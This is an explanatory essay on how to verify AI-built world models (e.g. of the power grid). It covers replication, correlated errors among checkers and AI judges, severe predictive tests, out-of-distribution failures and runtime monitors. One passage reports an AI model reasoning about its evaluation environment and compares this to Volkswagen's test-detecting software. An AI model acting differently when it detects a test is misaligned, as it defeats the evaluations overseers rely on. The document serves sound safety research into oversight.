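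### What repeating a study can reveal

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how fast the paper insulation in a transformer decays at normal running temperature. The decay takes decades, so the researchers keep samples in ovens at a much higher temperature for a few months, measure how much strength remains, and extrapolate. Their figure goes into the grid's world model.

Another researcher could rerun the analysis on the laboratory's own readings. This would expose a typing error, a bug in the code, or a published number that doesn't follow from the data. She could also analyse the readings in another equally reasonable way, perhaps by fitting a different curve, to see how much the answer depends on that choice. But if an oven's thermometer read five degrees too high, analysing the same readings again would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

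A second laboratory with new samples and its own ovens would probably expose the bad thermometer. It would also expose a fluke in the original samples and, in most cases, invented data. But suppose both laboratories keep the paper dry, while paper in a working transformer slowly takes up moisture and decays faster. The second laboratory will then confirm the first one's figure, even though that figure is wrong for transformers on the grid.

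Somebody can discover that only by testing the claim with a different method, such as opening retired transformers and measuring the paper inside. This method has a weakness too, since nobody knows exactly how hot those transformers ran over forty years. But it doesn't depend on keeping paper dry in an oven, so if the two methods agree, damp is an unlikely source of error.

Researchers now have good figures on how often published findings survive some of these checks, at least in the social sciences. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies with new data. It found statistically significant effects in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the average effect in the repeats was about half as large. The newest and largest project of this kind is SCORE, funded by the US defence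 research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018 and put samples of those claims through three checks.

| Check | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same analysis, same data | 143 papers | 74% matched the published result at least approximately, 54% precisely |
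| Other reasonable analyses, same data | 100 papers, at least five analysts each | 74% of analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size |
| Same question, new data | 164 papers | 49% gave a statistically significant result with the original pattern |

Low power does not easily explain the last row. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that the typical repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some decline was inevitable because the teams chose only positive findings to repeat, and chance will always have inflated a few of those. In about a tenth of the papers, however, the new data pointed significantly the other way. The figure of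 49% depends on what counts as success, and thirteen criteria gave rates from 29% to 75%.

These results matter for any world model that includes people. A modeller who copied effect sizes from journals would tend to exaggerate effects such as the drop in evening electricity demand after a price rise. Success rates also differed little between disciplines, so preferring economics to psychology wouldn't avoid the problem.

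Tyner and colleagues add that a successful repeat doesn't prove a claim either, because both studies may share a confound or a faulty measure, as the two ovens did. One kind of check also can't replace another. SCORE found only weak relationships between the different measures of credibility, so a paper whose analysis gives exactly the same results when rerun may still fail when tested with new data.

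### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose five checkers examine a component of a world model that contains an error, and each checker misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that all five miss the error is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

Now suppose that 10% of errors fall in a shared blind spot, a kind of error that every checker misses for the same reason. To keep each checker's overall miss rate at 20%, let each one miss a ninth of the remaining errors, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all five miss is then

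0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002.

This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although each checker is as good as before. Extra checkers reduce only the second term, which is already negligible, so even a thousand would let a tenth of errors through. In a world model with 1,000 components, 50 of them faulty, five independent checkers would leave an expected 0.016 faults, while five with the blind spot would leave about five. An evaluator who tested the checkers one at a time could not tell the two groups apart, because every checker in both groups scores 80%.

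Statisticians often summarise this kind of dependence as an effective number of checks. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two checkers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If each checker's error has variance σ², the average of n checkers has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent checkers would achieve the same variance with a smaller number,

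n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 100 and r = 0.5, n_eff is about 2. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so at that correlation no number of checkers would count as more than two independent ones.

The formula describes how much an average improves, and it can mislead when used to calculate how often all the checkers will miss the same error. In the blind-spot example the correlation is 4/9, so the five checkers count as 1.8. Raising 0.2 to the power 1.8 gives 0.055, but the true probability that all five miss is 0.10. The gap grows with more checkers, because the effective number rises towards 2.25 while the true probability stays at about 0.10. A safety case needs the joint miss rate itself, and the effective number is useful only as a warning about it.

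### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together once in a million uses.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs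 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than once per thousand tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

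Students working separately had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works to limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities had failures in common, and even the most experienced programmer of real-time systems shared several faults with other students.

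Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove individual faults first and leave those that come from common misconceptions. In the second case, a group of checkers could become more accurate and more alike at the same time, because their remaining errors would be shared.

Even so, the extra versions were useful. The counts in the paper imply that if three of the 27 programs were picked at random, at least two would fail on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. A majority vote among three programs therefore cuts failures roughly nineteenfold. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

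Knight and Leveson's experiment used students and one small problem, and they say the result might not generalize. After supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, they stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent, not the method as a whole. But whoever assumes independence has to prove it, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can do so at the reliability life-critical systems need. To show that versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to observe them for billions of hours, just as the grid's modellers would need centuries of records to establish their error rate.

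### Family trees of climate models

Climate science comes closer to the problem of AI-built world models, because it relies on many large models that no one can check in full. When two dozen of them project the same drop in rainfall, their agreement does not necessarily amount to two dozen independent checks.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They mapped how each model's simulation of the late twentieth century differed from observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. They then removed the pattern of error common to all the models and measured how similar the remaining patterns were. The 24 models were equivalent to about nine independent ones by one method and about seven and a half by the other. When they left the common error in, one of the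 methods gave only three to four. They estimated that a twenty-fifth model would add 1% to 1.5% to the information in the set, compared with about 4% for an independent model.

Much of the similarity between climate models comes from shared ancestry. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti and colleagues found that most models in a new generation had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with each other. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023), Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the code of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Kuma and colleagues note in an earlier draft that groups often copy an existing model and develop it under a new name, so a user who sees only the name may take it for an independent model.

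Copying a good ocean module is sensible, and a centre that wrote everything afresh would probably produce a worse model. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that models ought to agree wherever observations have settled how a process works, and need to be independent only where the observations leave room for error. This makes dependence hard to diagnose from results alone, since two models may give similar answers because both are right or because they share a fault. Choosing the best models doesn't solve the problem. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work in which models selected for performance, without regard to dependence, could give a worse average than models selected at random.

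Human experts therefore share blind spots too, so AI checkers could match them without being perfectly independent. Whether they do depends on how strongly AI systems' errors coincide, which several groups have measured.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

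When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for company and architecture. In one case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

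Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So the raw agreement between good models says little. A standard correction is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

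which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right and wrong together. Goel and colleagues refined it so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and so that it takes account of how confident each model was. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity rose with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). They explain that a marker accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the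 same one, and rejects a right answer to a question that it gets wrong. Such an AI checker would tend to approve the mistakes it shares with an AI modeller and to reject the modeller's real discoveries.

Random choice is a low standard for judging these figures, because good exam questions include tempting wrong answers, and people fall for the same ones. Errors in the answer key may also produce part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the study will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, a larger share of their supposed errors comes from the key. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied multiple-choice questions and found correlations, not causes.

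Three papers from 2026 examine the question in AI judges, which are models that assess other models' output. Such assessment is closer to what an auditor of a world model would do.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided the equivalent of only about 2.2 independent votes. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and no weighting of the nine could produce a third independent vote.

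*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared stronger and weaker judges. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a known preference, the frontier judges were more accurate than the open-weight ones (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), but they shared more of their errors. The average correlation between frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family alone. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges were hardly more accurate, and the pattern was weaker. A mix of GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, but the Gemini judges shared about as many as the open-weight judges. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, which could again be mistaken labels.

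*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of checker, "decision models", which are products from two vendors for scoring text against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Using each vendor's more expensive tier didn't remove the correlation. Possible causes include similar training, literal readings of the criteria, and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

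So stronger models do seem to make more similar mistakes, though there is some doubt about how much of this effect is real and how far it extends beyond short questions with fixed answers. None of these experiments gave the same task to a panel of human experts, so they can't show that AI panels are worse than human ones. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, but creative tasks are a poor proxy for auditing. Still, a panel with 2.2 effective votes is a weak basis for a safety certificate, whether or not a human panel would do better.

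### When repeating a study costs almost nothing

The most hopeful reply is that AI will make replication routine. Scientists repeat few studies because repeating one takes months and journals prefer new findings. An AI agent has no career to advance and could repeat every study.

For reruns this is already realistic. In 2024 researchers at Princeton published CORE-Bench, a test that gives an agent the code and data behind published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent has to get the code working and report the results. The best one completed 21% of the hardest tasks at the time. In late 2025 the Princeton team considered the test solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% with a better set of tools and some corrections to the grading. (The corrections were large, which shows that a faulty answer key is a practical concern and not only a theoretical one.)

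Rebuilding a study from its description is harder. In April 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether agents could recreate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The best agent scored 21%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The replications were graded against thousands of requirements, too many for people to mark, so OpenAI used another language model as the grader. If later agents resemble their grader more closely, some of their improvement in score may come from that resemblance rather than from better replications.

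SCORE's results suggest how much routine reruns could achieve. Its teams found usable data for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. They at least approximately reproduced 91% of results when authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A developer could require complete data and code for every component of a world model, and have agents rerun everything after each revision. Human science has never managed this, and it would remove a class of errors with little effort.

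Agents could also try many alternative analyses, as SCORE's volunteers did, so a modeller could learn within hours whether the insulation figure depends on the choice of curve. But SCORE's analysts disagreed partly because they were different people with different training. A hundred copies of one model may all fit the same curve, and their agreement would make the answer look more certain than it is.

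AI makes it far easier to check existing data than to collect new data. The oven tests still take months, and transformers have to be retired before anyone can open them. An agent could simulate any number of transformers, but their insulation would decay at whatever rate the simulation assumed. Large blackouts are rare, and nobody will cause one to test the model. A developer who reported "10,000 successful replications" might therefore mean 10,000 reruns, none of which could have revealed the damp paper.

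### Choosing checkers that fail differently

Engineers can try to design checks to be independent if they aren't independent by chance. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for causes that could disable all the duplicate parts at once and then change the design, rather than simply hoping the parts will fail separately.

Using models from several companies is the easiest way to diversify a panel, but it achieved little on RewardBench, where judges from different frontier providers had errors as correlated as those within one family. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture might not be enough. Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges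 on RewardBench, to 3.83, and raised it from 1.96 to 3.11 on the safety questions. The effective number ignores accuracy, however, so a panel could become more diverse but vote less accurately.

Such a panel may be better used to detect disagreement than to vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways turned signals to red when two programs disagreed. Both systems used disagreement as an alarm without treating agreement as proof, and such an alarm is useful even if the checkers share many faults. A world model's auditors could do the same by sending every disputed component to a human specialist, even when the dispute is ten to one. This would produce many false alarms, and it would still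 miss any faulty component that all the checkers wrongly approved.

The checks will share a smaller blind spot only if they get their evidence in different ways. One checker might search the literature, another might work only from raw measurements, and a third might derive limits from conservation of energy. If the whole literature on insulation describes dry paper, every model that learned from it may miss the effects of damp, but a fault record from a damp substation doesn't depend on that literature. Physical laboratories offer the same advantage if their experiments really differ. Ten robotic laboratories that received their instructions from one AI system could all test dry paper. It would be safer for a separate team to choose the method without seeing the first design.

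Developers can also measure how well this has worked by planting errors in a copy of the world model and counting how often each checker misses an error and how often all of them miss the same one. The second count gives a direct estimate of the joint miss rate, and a high rate would be a good reason to reject the panel. With AI checkers, developers can run this test thousands of times, which Knight and Leveson could not have done with students. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have already begun to have language models write many versions of a program, now that each version costs so little.

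A low figure would be harder to interpret. Whoever plants the errors can only plant kinds they have thought of, and an AI system from the same family as the checkers may leave out exactly the errors the checkers miss. Real mistakes that engineers found in old grid models after a blackout would make a fairer test, because they don't depend on what a tester thought to include. But there are few of them, and the checkers may have read the accident reports.

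## Testing a theory by its predictions

An AI checker may have read every published accident report, but it can't have read about accidents that haven't happened yet. If a model of the power grid predicts on Monday what Thursday's peak demand will be, anyone with access to the meters can see on Thursday how close the prediction was. They don't have to understand the model or trust its builder, whether that was a team of engineers or an AI system. Of the mechanisms that make science trustworthy, testing predictions therefore seems the least likely to weaken when machines do the theorising.

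### What makes a test severe

A correct prediction can be weak evidence for a theory. Almost any model would correctly predict that Britain's electricity demand on Thursday will be between 10 and 70 gigawatts. A prediction that demand will jump by 900 to 1,000 megawatts within three minutes of half-time in a football match could easily be wrong, so it would be stronger evidence if it came true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false theory would very probably fail it. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that a result supports a theory only if it agrees with the theory and the test would probably have produced worse agreement had the theory been false.

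Forecasters should commit to their predictions before the outcome is known. A modeller who already has the results can adjust the model until it fits them, and could have done the same with any other results, so a false model would pass as easily as a true one. Mayo thinks old data can also test a theory severely if nobody used them, even indirectly, to build it. But that is hard to establish for a person who remembers the data, and harder for an AI system that learned from much of the internet.

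The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a false model has only one chance in 1,000 of passing a test. An AI system might write 10,000 candidate models over a weekend, and if all of them are false, about ten will still pass. Someone who sees only those ten will see excellent records, even though every model is false. The models that pass need another test on new data, and anyone relying on the result has to know how many candidates were tested.

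### Proteins and weather

The best-known blind test in biology is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and laboratories may need months or years to determine that shape. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes have recently been measured but not published, or will soon be measured. Teams submit up to five predicted shapes for each protein, and assessors compare them with the laboratory results without knowing which team sent which. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

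In 2020, AlphaFold2, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4. The competition's organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory methods. This was a severe test, because a program that modelled protein folding wrongly would have almost no chance of placing hundreds of amino acids so accurately. The answer for one of the proteins could not have leaked, because nobody knew its shape. The biologist Andrei Lupas and his colleagues had tried for about ten years to work it out from their X-ray data, and they succeeded in half an hour using AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide.

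AlphaFold2 passed a test of one claim, that it can predict the shapes of the kinds of protein that laboratories can measure. Its score is not evidence that it can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or what a protein with no fixed shape will do.

Weather forecasts face a similar test every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI system called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. AIFS learned from past weather and issues forecasts four times a day for up to 15 days ahead. Nobody can revise a forecast once the weather has arrived. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beats the physics-based model on most quantities, with errors typically 5% to 15% lower in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is like having another half-day to a day of warning.

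In one respect these scores are better evidence than any special test, because ECMWF scores the forecasts that people use. But they too support only the claims they test. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes a second version of AIFS, which came into operation in May 2026 and also predicts ocean waves and more land-surface conditions. Those forecasts have to be scored separately. Haiden and Chevallier also report an important exception to the good results. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does, but it makes larger errors in their intensity because its storms are too weak.

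### Three million trials without a failure

A clean record has to be very long before it can rule out rare failures. The grid's modellers would need about 380 years of one, and the rule behind that figure is easy to derive. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains credible after a clean record, statisticians usually ask which value would make such a record only 5% likely:

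(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is about right, but it is a weak claim, because a car that failed once in a million miles on average would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence, the record only shows that the rate is below three in a million miles.

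Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A grid controller that makes a decision every four seconds will make three million in about 139 days. But conditions barely change from one decision to the next, and a run from April to August would not test the controller on a winter evening. For the rarest events, there may be hardly any trials. If a model had perfectly forecast the last 20 cyclones of the most severe category, its failure rate on such storms could still be as high as 14%.

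Engineers usually establish small failure rates by calculation instead of waiting for disasters. They test a theory severely where testing is easy, for example by measuring how a steel beam bends under many different loads, and then use the theory to calculate how often a bridge will fall. This works well if the theory remains correct in the conditions that make bridges fall.

### Storms outside the training data

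In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model remains correct in conditions more extreme than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia, from scratch on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they first removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then had it forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

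The control did nearly as well as a version trained on all the data, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023, but this version predicted from the start that the storm would weaken. In all of its forecasts, Lee stayed well short of Category 5 for the full five days. Someone relying on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm and found no sign of a mistake in the output.

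The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. This version could therefore have scored as well as the others in daily tests for years, until the first very strong storm.

In one encouraging result, Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, and the model could still forecast some of that region's Category 5 storms, apparently by using what it had learned from other regions. It did about as well as the fully trained version on three of the 13 storms. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, because different physical processes drive them.

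Later studies are more favourable to newer models, though none repeats this experiment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Among 41 storms from 2025, the best model gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did in about 90% of cases, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) found that such models also forecast record-breaking heat better than the physics-based forecasts in every region examined. But record heat in one place may be ordinary in another, so the models may well have learned from similar heat elsewhere, as FourCastNet did with cyclones.

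Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion about records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues found physics-based models better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Wessel and colleagues think such results come largely from comparing forecasts that consist of a single number. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast 35, so it will never forecast a record of 40, even though it may have captured the odds perfectly. A fairer measure is the continuous ranked probability score,

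CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and a lower score is better. The single forecast of 35 scores 5 whichever temperature occurs, while a forecast that gives each temperature a 50% chance scores 2.5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a related measure and found that even single-number AI models carried more information about extremes than the physics-based model in most settings. People therefore still have to choose the score, and with the same weather a different choice can produce a different winner.

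A system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from the early years. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create new situations. Even a routine upgrade can change the conditions. ECMWF found that the first multi-forecast version of AIFS performed worse when it started from data produced by an upgraded physics-based model, so it had to upgrade both models on the same day. In that case, ECMWF knew the change was coming and could test for it.

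### The right orbit from the wrong law

A theory can predict well and still be wrong about why things happen. Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the gravitational force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, so it also applies to tides, comets and spacecraft.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then gave it a small amount of extra training to predict the force on each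 planet. A model that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

To see what rule the transformer was following, they had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer had apparently learned rules of thumb that gave the right positions.

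Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added some noise in training. If the model could see 100 past positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. If it could see only the last two, quantities inside the network matched Newton's forces almost exactly. So an ordinary transformer can represent the right law, at least in this simple setting, if its designers constrain it suitably. (They could recognise the law only because they already knew which quantities to look for.)

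But the version that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, because noise in any single position affected it less. Anyone who chose between the two models by their predictions would have chosen the ellipse model, which did not include the forces.

A model that forecasts well without capturing the underlying physics may be good enough for a weather service, which does not change the weather. But a verifier uses a world model to work out what would happen if a controller did something new. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's past path does not predict where the spacecraft will go after it fires its engine. A grid model that has only learned which patterns tend to follow which may be just as unreliable at predicting the effect of an order that no operator has ever given. Sun and colleagues also found that FourCastNet's cyclones violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near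 the centre, even in the version that forecast strong storms fairly well. The newer models that Chalumeau and colleagues tested got part of the physics right, reproducing the relationship between strong winds and low pressures even though their peak winds were too weak.

### When the outcome is hard to measure

Scoring a prediction requires knowing what happened, but safety specifications often refer to things that nobody measures. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be able to include unobserved quantities, and even hypothetical ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. The probability of a blackout is also unobservable. Forecasters can check their 10% forecasts by collecting many of them and counting how often the event occurred, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts this way would require millions of them.

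A verifier also prevents some tests of its own model. If it rejects a plan because the model predicts an overloaded line, nobody carries out the plan or learns whether the line would have held. Operators find out when the verifier wrongly approves a plan, but seldom when it wrongly rejects one.

Even predictions of a physical quantity, such as wind speed, can be difficult to check. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Because ERA5 covers the whole globe, researchers often use it to score forecasts as well. But Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. A model could match it perfectly and still make every severe storm too weak. When they compared newer AI models with ECMWF's operational data instead, the models' winds were clearly too weak. They suspect that ERA5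 still influences these models, even though the models were trained further on the operational data.

Testing in a simulator carries a more severe form of the same risk. Engineers can run three million simulated trials in an afternoon and include as many storms as they like. They can also vary the simulator's settings at random, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the ways to get stronger evidence from tests. But if neither the simulator nor the world model includes the rooftop panels that disconnect when the frequency rises, no setting will produce the blackout. The three million trials then support a failure rate of one in a million only for the simulated grid. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about AI models that generate thousands of years of artificial climate. Users hope to use them to estimate how often the rarest storms occur, but the models may be unable to produce storms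 stronger than those in the few decades of data they were trained on.

### A builder that recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by driving the cars in ordinary conditions with measuring equipment on board.

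Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar weakness in all empirical evaluation of AI, because a system that detects features found only in the test environment could behave differently elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. METR has already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being evaluated.

A readable world model is less exposed to the problem than an AI agent, because engineers can inspect its equations, which give the same result whoever runs them. The builder could still have shaped it to do well on the expected tests. A neural simulator could also respond differently to unusual questions, and the questions that matter most for safety are unusual. The best protection is to measure performance in actual use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. Daily weather forecasts are already tested this way, but the method offers little help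 with a decision that people will make only once.

### Monitoring while the system runs

A runtime monitor keeps testing the world model's predictions during everyday operation by comparing them with incoming observations. When they disagree, it triggers a fallback, such as handing the grid over to a cautious backup controller. If the model allows only a definite set of outcomes, a single accurate reading outside that set proves the model wrong.

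If the model gives probabilities, the monitor has to accumulate evidence. One method compares the model with an alternative in which something has changed. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each reading by

(probability of the reading under the alternative) / (probability of the reading under the model).

If the world model is correct, the chance that this total will ever reach 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. If something has changed and each reading is twice as likely under the alternative, the total passes 1,000 after ten readings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a reading every four seconds, this takes 40 seconds. (In practice the total sinks while the model is right, so engineers keep resetting it, at the cost of more false alarms.)

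A monitor is useful only if detection and response together take less time than the harm does, and forty seconds can be too long. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. A wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost at once, and many small generators on local networks disconnected. Little more than a minute later, automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid.

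In other cases the harm begins long before the readings look unusual. Damp can weaken a transformer's insulation for years without changing the transformer's output, and the first reading that contradicts the model may come from the fault that destroys the transformer. If a drug's side effects take ten years to develop, or an engineered virus has left the laboratory, there would be no safe state to return to even after a prompt and correct alarm. Monitors therefore work best when small errors show up well before large ones and operators can still reverse what the system has done.

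### Enough evidence for what?

Even when a model has passed every test its builders could devise, whether people should rely on it depends on what happens if it is wrong. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. In his view, the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

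A simple calculation shows how much the standard can vary. Suppose using a model brings a benefit B if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and that p is the probability that it is wrong. Using it is worthwhile on average if

pL < (1 − p)B, which means p < B/(B + L).

A chemist who uses a predicted protein shape to choose her next experiment may save about a week if the prediction is right and lose about a week if it is wrong, so it only has to be right more often than not. If a grid controller would save £1 million in fuel but a blackout would cost £10 billion, the chance of a blackout has to be below about one in 10,000 for the controller to be worth using. Scientists could reasonably accept a paper on the same model for publication and still refuse to let the model control the grid.

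Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept anything. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This suits guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier reports a number and society decides what number is tolerable. But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make similar judgements much earlier in their research. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Each group had to decide whether to count borderline cases, and leaving them out makes the chemical look safer.

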